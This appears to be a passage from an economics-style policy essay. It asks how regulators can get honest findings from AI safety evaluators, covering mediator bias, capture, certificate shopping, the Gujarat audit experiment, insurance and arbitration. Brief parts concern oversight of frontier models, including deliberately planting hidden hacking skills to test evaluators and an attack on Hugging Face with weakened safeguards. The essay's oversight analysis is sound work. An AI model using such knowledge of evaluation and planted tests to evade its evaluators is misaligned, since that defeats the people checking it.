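He compares two attempts to persuade a government to back down. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's generals that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but they did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević. Russia warned Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have given the same warning even if Britain had been bluffing. Russia sympathised with Serbia and would probably have told Milošević if it thought he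 could hold out.

A neutral mediator can have the same problem as Haig if it cares only about peace. In a 2002 draft of the paper, Kydd illustrates this with two countries disputing a prize worth 1. The mediator has some evidence, right 60% of the time, about whether one country would fight to change the status quo. Suppose the evidence suggests that this country is weak. If the mediator tells the other country so, Kydd's formulas imply that the other country demands 0.5 of the prize and the mediator puts the probability of war at 20%. If the mediator lies and says the opponent is strong, the demand falls to 0.42 and the probability of war to 3%. A mediator that only wants peace will therefore always say that the opponent is strong, so nobody will listen to it.

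In this example, a mediator that loses as much from war as the country it advises is honest only if its concern for that country's share is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the country's own. A mediator that cared more than that would encourage the country to make the larger demand regardless of the evidence.

A side may accept a mediator biased against it, because refusing could look like an attempt to hide weakness. But Kydd's draft acknowledges that this depends on social expectations. If people took refusal as a sign of strength, every country would refuse.

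On the morning of 12 June, someone needed to convince Anthropic that the government would act within hours. A government institute might have said so whether or not it was true, so an investor or another AI company opposed to export controls would probably have been more convincing. Similarly, officials might have believed the bypass was narrow if they had heard it from a strict safety non-profit instead of an expert Anthropic had chosen.

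Fey and Ramsay object that Kydd assumes the mediator has its own information. Their theorem shows that bias cannot substitute for that information. In their own example, an unbiased mediator with independent knowledge can be honest if it has no preference between war and peace. So the problem with Kydd's neutral mediator is its eagerness for a deal, which a technical expert need not share. Fey and Ramsay's example of a well-informed mediator is Robert Gates, who visited India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. He used American intelligence and war games to show each government that it would not gain from a war.

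Kydd also concedes in the draft that if both sides are unsure about a fact, and neither is hiding its resolve, they may well believe an unbiased expert and prefer one. Much of the disagreement about what a model can do fits this description. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd finds that a mediator biased towards one side is ineffective when the parties' main problem is that they don't trust each other to cooperate.

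The historical evidence is mixed. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2011) finds that impartial mediators generally do better, and *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber, 2012) argues that biased mediation is relatively ineffective. Beber also argues that the mediators most likely to settle a dispute are unlikely to volunteer, so simply comparing success rates could mislead. However, *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* (Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues) reports support for Kydd in data from 1816 to 2001. It adds that mediators from democracies may be more credible because the press there is more likely to expose a deception. Mediators in wars often have military and financial power, so none of this is strong evidence about technical experts.

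### Advocates on opposite sides

A regulator could consult several biased experts instead of looking for one unbiased one. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied interested parties who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If a decision-maker is about to make a mistake, and some party would benefit from correcting it and can prove the facts, that party will speak up, so even a naive decision-maker reaches the right decision. A regulator that hears from only one party has to be sophisticated enough to treat its silence with suspicion.

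A safety non-profit that has found a way to use a model in an attack will gladly demonstrate it. Showing that a model is safe is harder, because a developer cannot prove that its model lacks a capability. The best evidence is a failed search by someone who wanted to succeed. A developer's own testers may be just as skilled as a critic, but the regulator can be more confident that the critic tried hard. The critic may not want to announce its failure and could keep asking for more time, so the regulator should know when the search began and set a deadline.

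Opposed advocates may also work harder than a neutral investigator. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made this argument in 1999 about investigators whose pay can depend only on the final decision. In an invented example, searching for evidence of danger and searching for evidence of safety each cost 1 and succeed half of the time. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the regulator keeps its existing policy. An investigator that is paid only when the policy changes earns the fee half of the time whether it does one search or both, so it has no reason to do the second. If it did both and the findings conflicted, it would also be tempted to hide one. If the regulator instead hires one advocate for each side and pays each only when the decision goes its way, each wins a quarter of the time when both search, and any fee above 4 makes searching worthwhile.

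*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) considers advisers who already know the facts and speak publicly, one after the other. If both lean the same way, the decision-maker gains nothing from adding the more biased one. In one example, the two advisers want decisions 0.025 and about 0.11 above the decision-maker's ideal. In the outcome they describe, the two together remove about 70% of the decision-maker's loss from ignorance, while the less biased adviser alone could remove 90%.

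If the advisers are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps unless both are extremists. It can help even when neither would reveal anything if consulted alone. However, the order matters, because an extremist who speaks last can remove the benefit.

A regulator that already consults a non-profit that wants a model blocked may learn little from a rival company that wants the same. A hospital or security firm that wants to use the model would be a better second expert to consult, provided it would still object to a really dangerous one.

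Experts can also be biased about some questions and not others. A company that sells security software, for example, may exaggerate the threat from a model but have no stake in which of two safeguards works better. According to Valsecchi, Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that when a decision has several dimensions, it can be possible to get full honesty from two perfectly informed experts, however biased they are. The decision-maker relies on each expert for the part of the question where that expert's interests match the decision-maker's. Battaglini found in 2004 that full honesty is no longer possible when the experts' information is imperfect, as it always is in tests of AI models.

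### Checking one report against another

A regulator can also ask two experts the same question separately and compare their answers. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, show that this can keep the experts honest even if they share a bias. The experts openly choose a test, see the same result and report it privately. If their reports conflict, the decision-maker knows that one of them lied but not which, and makes a decision that leaves both worse off than if they had told the truth.

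Atakan and colleagues prove that such a punishment always exists if the experts choose the test that suits them best, which may not be the most informative one. In their example, the decision-maker begins with a belief of 45%, and the experts choose a test that moves it to either 30% or 60%. The experts would no longer report honestly if they chose a test that settled the question.

In a release dispute, the British and American institutes could run the same secret test on the same version of a model. But if the regulator responds to conflicting reports by blocking the model, it will not deter an expert that wants the model blocked from lying. A restricted release might be a better punishment if both experts dislike it. Honest results can also differ, since models do not always give the same answer and testers may score the same answer differently, so the regulator would need to see the test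 records before accusing anyone of lying.

When the regulator does not know the experts' biases, consulting another expert may make its decision worse. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) finds that one expert can be better than two if the decision-maker is worried enough that some experts are extremely biased. *Fake Experts* (Lahr and Winkelmann, 2019) considers a decision-maker who can't tell which experts share its aims and which want the same decision regardless of the facts. The decision-maker would like to give the best-informed experts more weight, but doing so also gives more influence to any impostors among them. A rival AI company's bias, for example, is uncertain because the company may want a competitor's model blocked but may also fear that the same rule will apply to its own next release.

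### Experts who want to look competent

An expert that doesn't care what the regulator decides may still care about its reputation. Valsecchi describes a 2006 paper by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen in which experts want others to think they are good at forecasting. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that such an expert would gain by misreporting if its audience expected honesty. At best, the expert can communicate the direction of its evidence but not the strength. If the audience is already confident of the answer, the expert may communicate nothing.

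Suppose half of all experts read every test correctly and the other half do no better than a coin toss, and no expert knows which kind they are. An average expert is then right 75% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of models are safe. An expert who sees signs of danger should conclude that the chance of danger is only 25%, because dangerous models are rare and the expert may have misread the test.

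An expert believes there is a 25% chance that a model is dangerous, and the expert's audience will eventually learn the truth. If the audience expects honest reports, it will raise its estimate that the expert is competent from 50% to 67% after a correct report and cut it to zero after a wrong one. On average, that estimate will be 50% if the expert reports "safe" and 17% if the expert reports "dangerous", so the expert reports "safe". A regulator that counts harm twice as heavily as benefit would have blocked the model at a 25% chance of danger, but it is not told of the risk.

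The incentive changes if the audience learns the truth only about models that the regulator releases. A wrong clearance may then lead to a public disaster, while nobody can prove that a warning about a blocked model was wrong. A government institute in this position may become too cautious. Kydd's draft notes a similar problem with judging mediators, because if a concession is made and no war follows, nobody finds out whether the opponent would have fought without it.

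Concern for reputation can also make experts copy one another. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that if good experts tend to see the same evidence, an expert that speaks second may ignore its own findings and repeat the first expert's opinion, because the two will share the blame if both are wrong. A small testing group that disagrees with a well-known institute may worry that people will attribute the disagreement to its incompetence. The regulator can reduce this pressure by collecting each expert's findings before any of them sees the others'.

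Some experts exaggerate their differences instead. Valsecchi describes a model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which new experts overreact to fresh evidence to look talented, while established ones underreact because changing their minds would suggest they were wrong before. If AI testers behave the same way, a regulator should be a little sceptical of a dramatic first report from a new non-profit, and of a government institute that repeats last year's conclusion when the new model is much more capable.

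## Who appoints and pays the expert

An impartial expert can become biased toward whoever hires it. A testing firm that hopes for the developer's next contract has a reason to pass the current model, and a government scientist who hopes for promotion has a reason to confirm what the minister already believes. An expert is *captured* when money, career or dependence leads it to report what one side wants. Capture differs from the biases in the last section because a law or a contract can change the terms that cause it.

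### How much capture a regulator can tolerate

Suppose the expert in the running example is right 90% of the time if it is honest, but there is a probability *b* that the developer has captured it. A captured expert reports that every model is safe. Following an honest expert brings an average gain of 3.1 per model, while following a captured one means releasing everything, at an average loss of 1. The average gain is therefore

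3.1(1 − *b*) − *b* = 3.1 − 4.1*b*.

| Chance of capture | Average gain | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 10% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 17% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 26% |
| 50% | 1.05 | 37% |
| 76% | About 0 | 44% |

A regulator that gives harm and benefit equal weight can tolerate a lot of doubt about its expert. But if it counts harm twice as heavily, an honest expert is worth 1.2 to it and a captured one −12, so it should stop relying on clearances once the chance of capture is above about 9%.

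Warnings remain informative, because an expert controlled by the developer never issues one. Clearances are dangerous when the regulator wrongly believes the expert is honest. Without an expert, the regulator in the example would block every model and lose nothing.

If the regulator captures the expert instead, the expert calls every model dangerous and the regulator blocks them all, as it would have done without an expert. The expert's value falls to 3.1(1 − *b*), which is never below zero. But developers with safe models cannot release them, and they have little reason to open their systems to an expert they expect to side with the regulator.

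### The price of a false report

A developer with a dangerous model would pay up to 10 for a report that gets it released. An expert who cares only about money stays honest if

chance of detection × what the expert would lose > bribe.

If the bribe is 10 and the chance of detection is 25%, the expert must have at least 40 to lose. That minimum rises to 200 if the chance of detection is only 5%.

Fees alone can't put that much at stake. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to the developer and an audit earns the expert $500,000, within the range Brundage and colleagues give for their most basic level. At a 25% chance of detection, the expert would need to have $4 billion at stake to deter a $1 billion bribe, equal to the fees from 8,000 audits. Prison sentences and professional bans add to the deterrent, and a bribe that large is hard to hide. A more likely inducement is the prospect of another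 contract. If that is worth $2 million, the expert needs only $8 million at stake, which ordinary rules on independence might achieve.

In 1986, Jean Tirole analysed this kind of collusion in an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor can hide evidence about the worker but can't forge it, so the worker may pay the supervisor to hide it. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much to produce the evidence as the worker would pay to have it hidden.

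Rewarding the expert for each danger demonstrated suits dangerous capabilities in one respect, because a working attack is hard to fake. But each reward would have to be just over 10. An expert who finds 90% of dangerous models would collect it on 45% of all models. This would cost the regulator an average of 4.5 per model, which is more than the expert's work is worth. The regulator could recover some of this by cutting the expert's basic fee, if the expert can bear the risk of finding nothing.

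Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied a cheaper approach in 1993. In their model, a company has an inside auditor, who may collude with the manager, and an outside auditor, who won't collude but costs more. The owners sometimes do best by using the outside auditor only occasionally, to check on the inside one. A regulator could likewise let developers use commercial testers and have a government institute re-examine some of the models those testers clear.

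### Selling certificates

Experts who never lie can still serve the developer by choosing what to test for. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a monopoly certifier paid by sellers may reveal almost nothing. Suppose products come in four equally common grades, worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 to buyers, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is the lowest grade. If the certifier gives every product the same certificate, buyers will pay the average of 5 for a certified product, so every seller will pay up to 3 to be certified. If the certifier instead reports exact grades for a single fee, its most profitable fee is 4, which only sellers of the top two grades will pay, so it earns an average of 2 per product rather than 3.

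Lizzeri's certifier rejects products that are worth less than nothing, because they would lower the price buyers pay. A regulator pays no price, so a certifier of AI models has no such reason to be strict. In the running example, it could clear all of the safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones before the expected harm of a cleared model rose above 10. It could then sell clearances for 90% of models instead of 50%, at up to 10 each. The regulator would gain nothing, even though nobody had deceived it, because the certifier had chosen a test that misses 80% of dangerous models. So the regulator, or someone else with no interest in the fees, has to set the testing standard as well as license the testers.

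In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can restore the missing information. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro reached a less hopeful conclusion in 2012, after a financial crisis in which credit-rating agencies had given high grades to bad securities. In their model, issuers buy only the ratings they like, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition can then make matters worse, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can go to another.

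Shopping for experts does damage even when every expert is honest. For example, a developer could consult several experts who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and show the regulator a clean report if it gets one.

| Experts consulted | Dangerous models with at least one clean report | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.7 |
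| 15 | 79% | About 0 |

If the regulator saw all three reports in the second row and followed the majority, the average gain would be 3.75. Three examinations can be better or worse than one, depending on who sees the results. Requiring developers to register every examination before it starts would prevent most of this, but they could still sound out testers informally.

Konrad Stahl and Roland Strausz argued in 2017 that sellers, rather than buyers, should pay for certification. Sellers with good products buy it to prove their quality, so buyers learn something even when a seller doesn't get certified. Buyers use certification to inspect products they are unsure about, so if they are the ones paying, the certifier profits from keeping them unsure. This is a good argument for making developers pay for examinations, but Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier is always honest. A scheme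 can keep the advantage if developers pay and somebody else chooses the expert.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on such a scheme comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards looked strong on paper: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report.

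But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. A lottery moved 233 of them to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

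- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. These back-checks measured the same pollutants in the same place.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

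Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that they might. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants' readings for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, as above the legal limit. In the back-checks, 59% were above it.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
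| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

About 30% of plants submitted no audit, which could distort the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this, the fall in false reports was 19 percentage points instead of 23, still a reduction of about two-thirds. The particle readings show that some cheating continued.

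Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

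The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped. But the changes probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could still pay its auditor on the side, and without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues knew of no earlier reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. American reforms had mostly restricted what other services auditors could sell, although a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required credit-rating agencies to take their fees upfront.

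### What carries over to AI

Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy. A regulator could charge every developer a levy, draw an expert at random from an approved list when an examination is due, and pay the expert a fixed fee from the levy. Low prices are also a warning sign, because a tester that charges less than a thorough examination costs is probably not carrying one out.

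A lottery is less useful when few experts are eligible. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, and the organisations specialise. Apollo Research, for example, mostly tests for deception, and SecureBio for biological risks. If only two organisations can do a given test, the developer and the organisation chosen will both know that they will soon be paired again.

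The back-check is the hardest part to reproduce. A second team can measure a pollutant's true concentration with the same instruments, but there is no such reading for a dangerous capability, and a second expert who finds one may just have been more skilled or luckier than the first. Suppose an honest expert examines a model in the running example and a second honest expert re-examines it. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will contradict each other 18% of the time, so a regulator that punished every contradiction would punish a lot of honest people. But if the experts share the same methods, they may miss the same capability and appear to confirm each other.

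Paying experts for accuracy also requires many comparisons. With ten major examinations a year, back-checking 20% of them would produce only two, too few to tell a careless expert from an unlucky one.

One weaker check is to have another team rerun a sample of the tests, which is possible if the expert keeps full records and the developer preserves the exact version of the model. This would catch an expert who invented results or skipped the work, the main problem in Gujarat, but not one who chose a weak test.

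A regulator could also test the expert by planting something for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2012 theory by David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes the conditions a monitor is supposed to watch, then checks whether the monitor reports the change. For AI, the regulator could submit a model deliberately trained to have a hidden hacking skill. If a quarter of submissions were plants, an expert who passed everything would be wrong about those. However, planted skills may be easier to find than natural ones, and a developer that had to help disguise them could warn an expert it had captured.

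### AI evaluators as they are

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most private evaluators today, according to Brundage and colleagues. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, including donations from the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, and from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. These donors may well want stricter audits, but the insurer stands to gain from more auditing, and the employees probably own shares in companies that AVERI wants audited.

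Some support comes in kind. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Long tests of a large model are expensive, so an evaluator that lost its credits might have to test less thoroughly. This dependence is less of a worry if the developer is required to give the support and isn't doing the evaluator a favour. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

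Developers mostly still give evaluators access voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions to avoid losing access to the next model. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate". Public funding doesn't guarantee access. The British government funds AISI, but AISI did not have early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

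Shares in AI companies are another common conflict of interest, since many of the people best qualified to examine a model used to work for a developer. At Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion, a former employee with one hundred-thousandth of the company has shares worth nearly $10 million. Most of these companies are private, so their shares are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct stakes in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) favours a stricter rule, under which nobody may evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member own part of it. It would also stop evaluators from selling a company advice on how to fix the problems they find.

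Strict rules shrink a pool of experts that is already small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that waiting periods between jobs discourage recruits, and that regularly replacing evaluators means newcomers have to learn each developer's systems. It says that banning everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical and undesirable. One compromise from Brundage and colleagues is to let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

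The first common standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI, the research organisation RAND and five others founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, payment may not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. They should also keep full editorial control, according to the summary in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. That is hard to achieve. In METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on its confidential information.

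AEF-1 addresses the most blatant kind of capture, a fee for a favourable result. It does less to stop evaluators from favouring a client in the hope of future work. Financial auditors limit that risk by capping the share of their income that comes from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. There are barely enough frontier developers for that, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher cap or evaluators with other lines of business.

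Changing who pays would go further. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Developers would then no longer pay evaluators directly for individual reports. But if developers also run the fund, evaluators will still know which kind of report their funders prefer, so an independent body would have to control the appointments.

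Governments could pay instead. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audits in other American industries and found that who pays usually depends on who does the audit. Public agencies inspect nursing homes, for example, while private firms audit children's toys. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, recommend that publicly accountable bodies play a larger role in developing tests for the most serious risks, where both developers and private evaluators have other incentives. They accept that government institutes are expensive and may do little to help private evaluators grow. In a dispute over a model's release, a public institute also has to be independent of the officials who want to block it. CAISI did not have that independence because it was part of the Commerce Department.

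### Insurers in place of hired verifiers

Several American proposals would have governments license private verifiers, whom developers would choose and pay. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this repeats the mistake made with credit-rating agencies. Revoking the licences of lenient verifiers would not help much, because a government able to recognise leniency would hardly need the verifiers. He would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurers who judge the risk also pay if they get it wrong.

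In the running example, suppose courts make developers pay for all the harm they cause, and every developer must insure against it. The insurer hires an honest expert who is right 90% of the time. The insurer expects to pay out 3.8 after a clean report and 18.2 after a bad one, and charges roughly those amounts as premiums. Release is worth 10, so developers buy insurance only after a clean report. The average gain is 3.1, the same as when a regulator follows an honest expert. Unlike the regulator, though, the insurer loses money if the expert is wrong, so it has a financial reason to prevent capture and pay for better tests. The government only has to check that the developer is insured and that the insurer can pay.

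Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that certifies product safety. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which is an apparent conflict of interest, but he thinks the system still works because customers could be hurt by the products they buy and so press manufacturers to make them safe. An AI model can harm people who never bought or used it, so customers put less pressure on its developer.

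Insurers have little data on AI disasters, but Weil points out that they covered satellites before any had been lost and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They can charge more when they are unsure, which rewards developers whose models are easier to examine. He answers the objection that AI changes too fast by proposing yearly policies that cover the whole company, with a reassessment after a major event such as a new training run. These are reasonable answers, but Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies.

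Competition among insurers could also favor those that underestimate the risk, because a developer will tend to choose the lowest premium. An insurer that underestimates the risk of car accidents soon learns its mistake from the claims, but one that underestimates the risk of rare disasters could collect premiums for years before finding out.

The most serious difficulty, as Weil acknowledges, is that some losses are too large to insure. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could cover. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no reason to care how much worse the catastrophe could be. Suppose the dangerous model's expected harm of 20 comes from a 2% chance of a disaster that costs 1,000, while a safe model is certain to cause harm of 2. An insurer that can pay at most 100 expects to pay 2 for either model, so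 it would charge the same premium for both and has no reason to find out which one it is insuring. Its premium for the dangerous model would exceed the 10 that release is worth only if it could pay more than 500.

Weil suggests several ways to cover larger losses. Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damage from a catastrophe that any of them causes, much as American nuclear operators do. That would make more money available for each claim and give companies a reason to watch their rivals. The government could also pay for losses above a limit, as it does for terrorism. This would compensate victims but would not by itself make the insurer more careful, because the insurer would still lose no more than 100. Courts could also punish near misses in proportion to the disaster that almost happened, if someone discovers them.

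Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses reduce the risk of extreme ones. For instance, the weakened safeguards and failed containment behind the attack on Hugging Face could contribute to something much worse. This is plausible for hacking, where small incidents are common enough to produce claims, but less convincing for a model that can help design a pathogen, because the first incident may be a large one. For risks that premiums do not reflect, Weil would make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight. The officials in charge of that oversight would still need their own expert, and would have to decide how to appoint and pay one.

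## What force the expert's finding has

An accurate and independent expert is of little use if the regulator can simply ignore the report. A law or contract can make the finding advisory, require anyone who rejects it to prove it wrong, attach an automatic consequence to it, or make it final. The more force a finding has, the harder it is for a stubborn regulator to ignore, and the more damage a mistaken or corrupt expert can do.

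### Advice

Advice is enough when the regulator and the expert want the same thing. In the running example, a regulator that weighs harm and benefit equally will follow an expert who is right 90% of the time without being required to, because this raises the average gain from 0 to 3.1.

A regulator that counts harm three times as heavily as benefit blocks the model even after a clean report, because it counts the expected harm of 3.8 as 11.4. Developers will foresee this. Suppose an examination means a loss of 3 for the developer in staff time and exposed secrets. A developer with a safe model gets a clean report nine times out of ten, so if the regulator always follows clean reports, the examination is worth 9 to the developer, or 6 after subtracting the loss. If the regulator follows fewer than a third of clean reports, the developer does better to refuse the examination, and the regulator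 never sees the evidence.

A developer that needs no permission to release has even less reason to cooperate. If its model is safe, its payoff is 10 without an examination, but averages only 9 with one if the regulator acts on false alarms. Voluntary schemes therefore depend on developers who want outside credibility or fear something worse than an examination.

Developers may also worry that the regulator will use what they disclose against them. An expert with access to a company's records may see much more than the disputed capability. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the expert finds an unrelated breach of the law, and that the developer would lose 40 if the regulator pursued it. The expected loss is 8, which is more than the 6 that a developer with a safe model stood to gain, so that developer keeps the expert out.

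A promise not to use such discoveries would get the developer to cooperate again, though it might also protect real wrongdoing. American aviation has a workable compromise. Pilots report safety incidents to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported in time, but not for crimes or accidents. Under a similar rule for AI, the expert could pass on only what bears on the disputed capability, plus any other serious danger it finds.

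### Shifting the burden of proof

A law could give a clean report more weight by allowing the model's release unless the regulator proves that it is too dangerous. After a clean report from an expert who is right 90% of the time, the chance of danger in the running example is 10%. Blocking the model makes sense only if that chance is above 4/9. To raise it that far, the regulator needs new evidence that is more than 7.2 times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. A flag from an independent second test would be enough if the test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a ratio of 9, but not if it flags 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4.

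This gives both sides a reason to prepare. The developer will want an early examination, because a clean report is now useful even if the regulator dislikes it. The regulator will want evidence it can show at a hearing. If its best evidence is secret intelligence, it must either reveal the intelligence or lose the case.

The burden is much heavier when it falls on the developer. After a warning from the same expert, the chance of danger is 90%, and the developer has to bring it below 4/9. The developer's best evidence is usually a failed search for the capability. Even if such a search never raises a false alarm, it must be able to find the capability in at least 91% of the models that have it. Few tests of a new capability are that good, so requiring the developer to disprove a warning is close to a ban.

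### Automatic consequences

Under an automatic rule, the model can be released after a clean report and is restricted after a warning, without an official having to decide. This protects developers from a regulator that would ignore the report, but it also excludes anything the regulator knows that the expert doesn't.

If the regulator's intelligence can identify half of the dangerous models that the expert wrongly clears, using it would raise the average gain from 3.1 to 3.35. But a regulator with the discretion to use it can also reject clean reports for bad reasons, such as fear of blame. If it rejects more than about 7% of the remaining clean reports for such reasons, the automatic rule is better.

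Once the expert's finding has automatic consequences, the regulator and the developer will fight earlier, over the wording of the test and the score that triggers a restriction. An expert who wants to avoid conflict also has a reason to adjust any result close to that score.

Giving the expert's finding more force also gives developers more to gain from bribing the expert. If release is worth 10 to a developer with a dangerous model, a false clean report is worth 5 when the regulator follows only half of all clean reports, and 10 when release is automatic. A scheme that gives the finding more force therefore needs stronger rules on who appoints and pays the expert.

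These problems are smaller when the automatic consequence is mild, such as a hearing or a short pause. If the developer earns the 10 evenly over two years, a two-week pause costs it about 0.2, so a false alarm does little harm.

### Conventional and final-offer arbitration

An expert whose decision binds both sides is an arbitrator. Most research on arbitration concerns wage disputes, but it applies reasonably well to other numerical terms, such as how many weeks a developer must limit a model to vetted customers before releasing it fully.

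In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator imposes whatever length seems right. If the arbitrator tends to split the difference, each side gains by exaggerating. A regulator that wants eight weeks will ask for 16, the developer will offer none, and neither will concede anything before arbitration. In 1966 Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration as a remedy. The arbitrator must pick one of the two offers without changing it, so an extreme offer is likely to lose.

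Stevens hoped final-offer arbitration would push the two sides towards agreement. Henry Farber's 1980 model shows why it may leave a gap between their offers. Suppose both sides expect the arbitrator's preferred length to be normally distributed, with a mean of 6 weeks and a standard deviation of 2. The arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to that length. The developer wants as few weeks as possible, the regulator wants as many as possible, and neither minds risk.

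In equilibrium each offer has an even chance of winning, so the midpoint between them is 6. The regulator's choice of offer then involves a trade-off. Asking for one more week gains it a week whenever the arbitrator picks its offer, which is half of the time. But the midpoint moves up by half a week, which makes the arbitrator about 10 percentage points less likely to pick that offer, and losing costs the regulator the whole gap between the offers. The two effects cancel when the gap is about 5 weeks. Trainor, in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, gives the general formula for the offers:

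mean ± √(π × variance ÷ 2)

With a variance of 4, the second term is 2.5, so the developer offers 3.5 weeks and the regulator asks for 8.5. *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* works out the conditions for such an equilibrium and shows that the offers do not converge on the median. They are closer together, though, when the arbitrator is more predictable.

| Standard deviation of the arbitrator's preferred length | Developer offers | Regulator asks for | Gap |
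|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 weeks | 3.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 week | 4.7 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Half a week | 5.4 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

An expert can become more predictable by publishing its standards and the reasons for its past decisions. But there are no past decisions to consult for the first model with a new capability, so the regulator's and developer's offers will probably be far apart when the dispute matters most.

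Either form of arbitration gives an average of 6 weeks in this example. If each side would give up as much as half a week to avoid arbitration, both would prefer any settlement between 5.5 and 6.5 weeks to arbitrating. Final-offer arbitration gives cautious parties an extra reason to settle, because the result can only be 3.5 or 8.5 weeks.

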